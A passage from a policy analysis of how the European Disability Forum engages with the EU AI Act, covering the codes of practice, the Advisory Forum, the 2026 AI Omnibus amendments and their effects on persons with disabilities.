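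None of the code's chapters is devoted to disability or accessibility. The code adds no obligations to those in the Act, so it could not have filled the gap on accessibility. Disability can still be covered indirectly, through discrimination. Recital 110 lists harmful bias among the possible systemic risks, and Noori concludes that providers of the largest models must address bias against persons with disabilities.

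The text does not fully support that conclusion. The recital is not binding, and under the code these providers must always assess only four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not one of them, so the code requires a provider to address it only after identifying it as a systemic risk. Noori's examples of systemic risk include a chatbot that encouraged an autistic teenager to harm himself after his parents tried to limit his screen time. A single incident, though serious, does not establish a risk that spreads at scale.

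Noori mentions the code and the related guidelines "for awareness" and tells members that they need not study them, because the documents are very technical and because the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models, which leaves national organisations little to influence. The advice is sensible for a small organisation, but it leaves EDF's secretariat in Brussels to follow the rules for the chatbots that many people in its member organisations use.

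Noori instead directs national organisations to the voluntary codes of conduct under Article 95, which can cover accessibility. The codes should have clear objectives and indicators to measure progress. Disability organisations can help write them, and Noori recommends approaching consumer organisations, which have experience with product safety law.

In 2021, EDF had objected to leaving accessibility to codes of conduct. Its present advice reflects the AI Act's lack of a stronger instrument for lower-risk systems. The advice makes a small error in telling members to contact the ministry that will draft the national code. Under Article 95, companies, deployers or their associations draw up the codes, and governments and the AI Office encourage them to do so. Members therefore need to persuade industry associations as well as ministries. The Act sets no penalty for a company that refuses to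 sign a code.

The second code of practice, on the transparency of AI-generated content, relates more directly to accessibility. It supports the duties in Article 50 to mark such content and label deepfakes, including the rule that notices must be accessible. Without that rule, a notice could be a visual symbol with no text alternative for blind people, or a spoken warning that deaf people cannot hear. According to the European Commission, about 190 organisations signed the code before those duties began to apply.

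EDF has a particular interest in these labels. Noori (2025), in *Point d'EDF sur l'IA et le handicap*, reported on AI-generated social media accounts that pose as people with Down syndrome. Some of these accounts promote adult content or falsely claim to raise money for charities. A label would help viewers recognise such videos if the people behind them comply.

### What EDF submitted to the Commission

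EDF's explanations of these documents do not show that it influenced them. Its review of 2025 mentions consultations with the Commission on the AI Act, including discussions on protecting persons with disabilities, but does not identify the consultations. EDF's project page, *Ongoing Disability Inclusive Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, lists a January 2025 civil society statement on the Act's guidelines, issued shortly before the Commission published those on prohibited practices. The statement is evidence of joint advocacy rather than of a separate EDF submission.

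The project page lists no EDF submission on the high-risk guidelines, either code of practice or the impact assessment template. However, the page is incomplete. It omits a formal reply EDF sent on 21 May 2025, which concerned the Apply AI Strategy (the Commission's plan to increase the use of AI in industry and public services) rather than the interpretation of the AI Act.

In the European Disability Forum's reply, *Feedback from* (2025), Noori argued that AI works best for average individuals and that persons with disabilities often fall outside the statistical norm. The market alone will therefore serve them badly, so EDF asked for public funding for AI that supports accessibility, inclusive education and independent living, even where it is not profitable.

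EDF's most practical proposal was for the EU's AI Factories and Digital Innovation Hubs, which support companies that develop or adopt AI, to teach inclusive design. Small companies cannot each organise a dialogue with disability representatives. The centres would also train persons with disabilities to test ideas and prototypes, and pay them for their time. This would reach developers of low-risk products, which Article 16(l) does not cover.

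EDF also asked for small open-source models that can run on ordinary computers. A lawyer or doctor with a disability may need speech-to-text software but be unable to send confidential conversations to an outside company. In the reply, EDF treats AI as a way into work as well as a source of discrimination. On migration, EDF asked the Commission to discourage the use of AI and called emotion recognition pseudoscientific.

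### The Advisory Forum

The Advisory Forum could give disability organisations a regular role in this work. Article 67 of the Act establishes it to advise the Commission and the AI Board, which brings together the member states. Its membership must balance commercial and non-commercial interests. Noori reported in October 2025 that EDF had applied for a seat and that, to its knowledge, four of its members had too.

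The call for applications closed in September 2025, but the Commission did not announce the members for months. On 29 April 2026, 30 organisations and five individuals, including EDF, the European Council of Autistic People and the Swedish Disability Rights Federation, wrote to Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office, to ask for a timetable. Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency surrounding the establishment* argued that without the Forum, discussions took place mainly between the AI Office and the AI Board, and that groups without contacts in Brussels found it hard to contribute, particularly those working with the communities most at risk.

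The Commission appointed the Advisory Forum on 1 June 2026, choosing 174 members from more than 700 applicants. When the Forum first met on 19 June, negotiations on the AI Omnibus were almost over, and the Council adopted the Omnibus ten days later. The Forum could still contribute to other work. According to Advertising Information Group's *AIG Newsletter 6 July 2026* (2026), the Commission presented the draft code on AI-generated content at the meeting and asked for first reactions to its draft guidance on classifying high-risk systems. The consultation remained open until 23 July.

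The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which coordinated the April letter, doubts that the membership is balanced. Its *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) counts 36 members from organisations registered as non-profit, about a fifth of the total. This alone does not prove a breach of Article 67, because academics can also represent non-commercial interests. But the figure may overstate the number of rights groups, since trade associations can be non-profit too.

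EDF had promised to tell its readers the result of its application, but none of the headlines on its project page, which runs to November 2026, announces a seat for EDF or one of its members. By contrast, ECNL announced that its Karolina Iwańska had been selected, and ERGO Network's *Roma voices enter EU AI governance* (2026) announced that the network was the only Roma civil society organisation on the Forum. EDF's silence suggests, but does not prove, that it did not get a seat. The Commission's Register of Expert Groups holds the official list of members.

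The Advisory Forum prepares opinions at the request of the Commission or the AI Board, so a seat would offer influence but no veto. Members are unpaid, according to ECTP, a construction research platform that reposted the call for applications. This makes participation harder for small disability organisations than for companies with policy departments.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026), the Commission must consult the Forum when preparing requests for AI standards. This may be the Forum's most valuable power for EDF. The current request omits the accessibility duty in Article 16, and a disability organisation on the Forum could argue for including it in the next one.

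## The 2026 amendments and EDF's objections

The European Commission proposed the AI Omnibus on 19 November 2025, less than nine months before most of the AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply. It was packaged with the Data Omnibus, which would change the GDPR and other data laws. Parliament and the Council agreed on the AI text on 7 May 2026. Parliament adopted it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council adopted it on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* by the law firm White & Case. That was six days before the high-risk rules were originally due to apply to AI used in hiring, benefits and the other Annex III areas.

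The official reasons are delay and cost. According to the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), delays in preparing standards for high-risk systems and in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment bodies made compliance more burdensome than expected, and keeping the August 2026 date would have raised costs further. Wójtowicz (2026), in *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation*, sees the law as part of a wider deregulatory turn that followed Mario Draghi's and Enrico Letta's reports for the Commission. EDF blames diplomatic pressure and pressure from technology companies.

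EDF set out its objections in *A briefing explaining the AI omnibus deal* (2026), which Noori wrote after Parliament's vote, and in a summary, *6 ways the AI Omnibus weakens protections for persons with disabilities*. Together they cover six changes.

### Sensitive data for bias testing

The GDPR gives special protection to health data, which usually includes information about a person's disability. Article 10(5) of the 2024 Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data without consent where this was strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The Omnibus moves this exception to a new Article 4a and extends it to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. An employer that uses hiring software can now rely on it, and so can the maker of a low-risk speech recognition app.

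The same conditions apply to all of them. An organisation may use the data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate for the purpose. It must limit re-use, control access and protect the data, for example by replacing names with codes (pseudonymisation). It may not pass the data to anyone else. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, and it must record why it needed them.

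EDF agrees that developers must find and correct bias but objects to this way of doing it, because companies and public bodies would largely decide for themselves when they need the data and whether they have kept within the limits. EDF also fears that developers will use the voices, faces and signing of persons with disabilities to improve their products without consent or payment.

The case for using the data is that some discrimination cannot be detected without them. Suppose hiring software screens 10,000 qualified applicants, 100 of them deaf, and wrongly rejects 5% of the hearing applicants but 40% of the deaf ones. The overall error rate is 5.35%. An employer that does not know who is deaf sees only that figure and has no reason to suspect a problem. Synthetic data may not help because, as EDF itself points out, they can reproduce the gaps in the data used to generate them.

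Other tests need no personal data. In the 2021 study that EDF's guide uses, Venkit and Wilson changed one word in an invented sentence and compared the scores. The software they tested predates today's large language models, so the scores are poor evidence about current systems, but developers can still use the method. Article 4a does not allow the use of real people's health data where such a test is enough.

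Speech recognition illustrates EDF's concern about extraction. If a product misunderstands people with atypical speech, the company may need to train it on recordings of them to correct that bias, and the same training improves the product it sells. The company must delete the recordings afterwards, but it keeps the improved model, and Article 4a does not require it to pay the speakers. The article does not give companies a right to demand recordings, so a company without any still has to find willing speakers. The risk is greater when a company already has recordings, for example from customer calls.

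The equality bodies take a milder view than EDF. Equinet and ENNHRI, the network of national human rights institutions, issued a joint statement on the proposal on 12 March 2026, which the Dutch institute, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens (2026), sent to the Dutch Senate. They "generally endorse" the wider legal basis, provided that strict necessity and the existing safeguards remain. EDF cites their warning that the change could normalise the mass collection of sensitive data but omits their conditional support.

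The final text meets much of what Equinet and ENNHRI asked for. In March, Parliament's negotiators proposed dropping the word "strict" for systems that are not high-risk, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs finalise their negotiations on report revising AI Act*. The adopted article keeps the word and applies every safeguard to every user of the exception. The National Law Review reported that the EU's data protection authorities had also asked for strict necessity and a clearly limited scope. But lawmakers did not exclude children's data, despite a request from more than 80 children's rights and mental health organisations and experts. They also did not tie the wider permission to a duty to test for bias, although the two networks wanted it linked to concrete anti-discrimination obligations.

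EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper with eight other groups, is closer to EDF's position. It calls pseudonymisation insufficient because AI tools can identify people from coded data. That danger is probably greatest for people with rare conditions. EDRi also sees a gap in oversight of systems outside the high-risk tier, which are exempt from most of the Act's requirements. Data protection authorities can inspect an organisation's records, but nobody has to approve the processing in advance.

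EDF is therefore right that the checks are weak, but its objection to the wider scope is less convincing. Many tools that persons with disabilities depend on are low-risk, and the old exception would not have helped their makers test for bias. However, the timing supports EDF's concern, because the permission already applies, while the duty on high-risk providers to look for bias starts in December 2027 at the earliest.

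### Equality bodies' access to documents

Under the 2024 version of Article 77, equality bodies and other fundamental rights authorities could ask providers and deployers directly for documents on high-risk systems. They must now ask the market surveillance authority, which, where necessary, has to obtain the documents from the company "without undue delay".

EDF objects that this makes bodies with expertise in discrimination depend on an authority that specialises mainly in product safety. An overstretched authority could delay requests or filter what it passes on. Equinet and ENNHRI raised the same concerns and added that the proposal could conflict with the EU directive on standards for equality bodies, which requires effective access to the information needed to establish discrimination.

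Lawmakers replied in recital 36 that the change clarifies cooperation and that authorities keep any power they have under other laws to question companies directly. This assurance removes most of the conflict with the directive, but it helps equality bodies with strong investigative powers under national law more than those that were relying on the AI Act. When the same company or corporate group develops both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, the AI Office is usually the supervisor, so a national equality body would probably have to send its request to the AI Office in Brussels.

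The effect will be small at first because Article 77 covers documents that companies create or keep under the Act, and most of the duties to produce them do not yet apply.

### The delay

The high-risk rules for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. EDF objects that AI can meanwhile influence decisions about jobs, education and benefits without the safeguards the Act promised.

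The best argument for the delay is that companies and authorities were not ready. Equinet and ENNHRI answered that harmonised standards are voluntary, so a company can comply without them, and that the Commission could have issued its own common specifications. They accepted that unprepared authorities might weaken enforcement but saw no reason to suspend the duties themselves. Their answer is persuasive for large providers but less so for a small company that would have had to interpret the requirements alone. The final text improves on the proposal by setting fixed dates instead of making the start date depend on the Commission confirming that support was available.

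EDF's briefing omits a rule that could matter more than the 16-month delay. Under Article 111(2), a system already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. The 2024 Act contained the same exemption, but the delay extends it to any system launched before December 2027. According to recital 39, selling one unit before that date exempts later units of the same model. A private employer could therefore buy unchanged hiring software in 2029 that never had to meet the accessibility duty. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. EDF's members will need to know about this exemption, so it belongs in the next edition of the national guide.

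### The new bans, AI literacy and registration

The Omnibus bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their consent. The bans have applied since 2 December 2026. They cover providers who intend such use, and providers who fail to take reasonable precautions when such use is foreseeable and easy to reproduce. Deployers violate the bans only if they use a system to generate such material.

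EDF welcomes the bans but thinks that a new prohibition needed its own procedure, with more time for consultation and drafting. EDRi agrees and also warns that vague wording could lead companies to remove lawful sexual expression and health information. Supporters can reply that the harm was urgent after the scandal over the chatbot Grok, and that the Commission had identified the gap in its review of the Act. The ban on intimate material protects only identifiable people, a limit that matters to EDF. It does not cover sexual images of an invented woman with Down syndrome, such as those that fake social media accounts use to attract viewers.

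The 2024 Act's AI literacy rule required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. They must now take measures to help staff develop that understanding, but need not guarantee any particular level. EDF gives the example of an official who lacks experience of disability and trusts an AI recommendation on benefits too readily. The Commission, citing the burden on smaller companies, had proposed replacing the duty with encouragement by governments, so the final text is a compromise. The change weakens the duty less than EDF suggests, since the old rule required only best efforts. Article 26 will separately require deployers of high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence and training, but this requirement is among those postponed.

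The Commission also wanted to end public registration for Annex III systems that their providers consider not to be high-risk. Lawmakers kept registration, which EDF counts as a preserved safeguard, but they no longer require the public entry to include the summary of the provider's reasons or the countries where the system is on the market. In recital 22, they argue that shorter entries are more proportionate and that authorities can still request the full assessment. Disability organisations have no right to request it and must rely on the public entries. EDF advises its members to search the database for systems used in their country, but entries for this group of systems no longer have to list countries.

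### Accessibility in machinery

EDF's list omits an amendment that reduces the accessibility duty EDF won in 2024. The Omnibus moves machinery to the part of Annex I where the AI Act's high-risk duties, including the accessibility duty in Article 16(l), do not apply directly. The Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation by August 2028, but the provisions it must reflect do not include Article 16. A worker with a disability who operates an industrial robot with an AI safety component may therefore lose this protection unless the Commission includes accessibility anyway.

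EDRi criticises the move for other reasons, including the risk that bias and the monitoring of workers will receive less attention under product safety law. Other regulated products are better protected. Where product law offers equivalent protection, the Commission may limit only the duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 for them, which do not include the accessibility duty.

### A claim for disability benefits in late 2026

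Suppose that in November 2026 a city's social office starts using software to read disability benefit claims and recommend whether to approve them. An official makes the final decision. The software falls under Annex III, but most protections attached to that category do not yet apply.

| Protection | Position in December 2026 | When it binds this software |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on exploiting disability and on social scoring (Article 5) | In force | Now |
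| Measures to support staff's AI literacy (Article 4) | In force, in the weaker form | Now |
| Data protection under the GDPR | In force | Now |
| Accessible website or app for submitting claims (Web Accessibility Directive) | In force | Now |
| Accessibility of the AI system (Article 16(l)) | Postponed | By 2 August 2030 |
| Checks for bias in data (Article 10) | Postponed | By 2 August 2030 |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Postponed | By 2 August 2030 |
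| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | Formally in force | Uncertain |

A system that first comes onto the market after 2 December 2027 must meet the postponed rules from the start. A system that a public authority was already using has until August 2030, unless its design changes significantly after December 2027. An official who uses a screen reader, or a claimant whose condition is rare in the training data, could wait almost four years for the system to comply.

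It is less clear when the right to an explanation starts to apply. The Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. A claimant could argue that lawmakers listed what they wanted to delay and left this right out. The social office probably has the better argument, because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027. Article 111(2) also exempts the operators of existing systems from everything in the Regulation except the bans in Article 5.

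The claimant would do better to rely on national rules about giving reasons for official decisions and on the GDPR, which restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if the person who decides draws strongly on it. This could help the claimant if the official almost always follows the software. The European consumer organisation BEUC has asked for EU guidelines to make explanations meaningful and connect them to ways of challenging a decision, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026).

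### The data protection proposals

The GDPR matters more during the delay, and the Data Omnibus would amend it. That proposal was still going through the legislative process in July 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). In its June briefing, EDF cited Laura Caroli, whom it calls one of the AI Act's architects, as saying that the most serious threats to fundamental rights may come from the Data Omnibus. She points to a narrower definition of personal data and to the treatment of AI training as a legitimate interest, which would give companies a legal ground for using personal data without consent.

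Equinet and ENNHRI explained that, under the new definition, the same information could count as personal data for one organisation and not for another, depending on whether each could identify the person. A developer holding coded records of speech therapy patients might then argue that the GDPR does not apply to it, even though the clinic could name every patient. The conditions in Article 4a would offer little protection in that case, because they cover only personal data.

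The two networks also oppose wider exceptions to the duty to tell people how an organisation uses their data, and a rewording of the rule on automated decisions. The rewording would mainly affect decisions about contracts, such as those for jobs, loans and insurance, so it threatens job applicants more directly than benefits claimants. EDRi adds that the Data Omnibus would let developers keep sensitive data in AI datasets where removing it is disproportionately difficult. This goes further than Article 4a, which requires deletion after bias testing, and is closer to the unpaid use of disability data that EDF fears.
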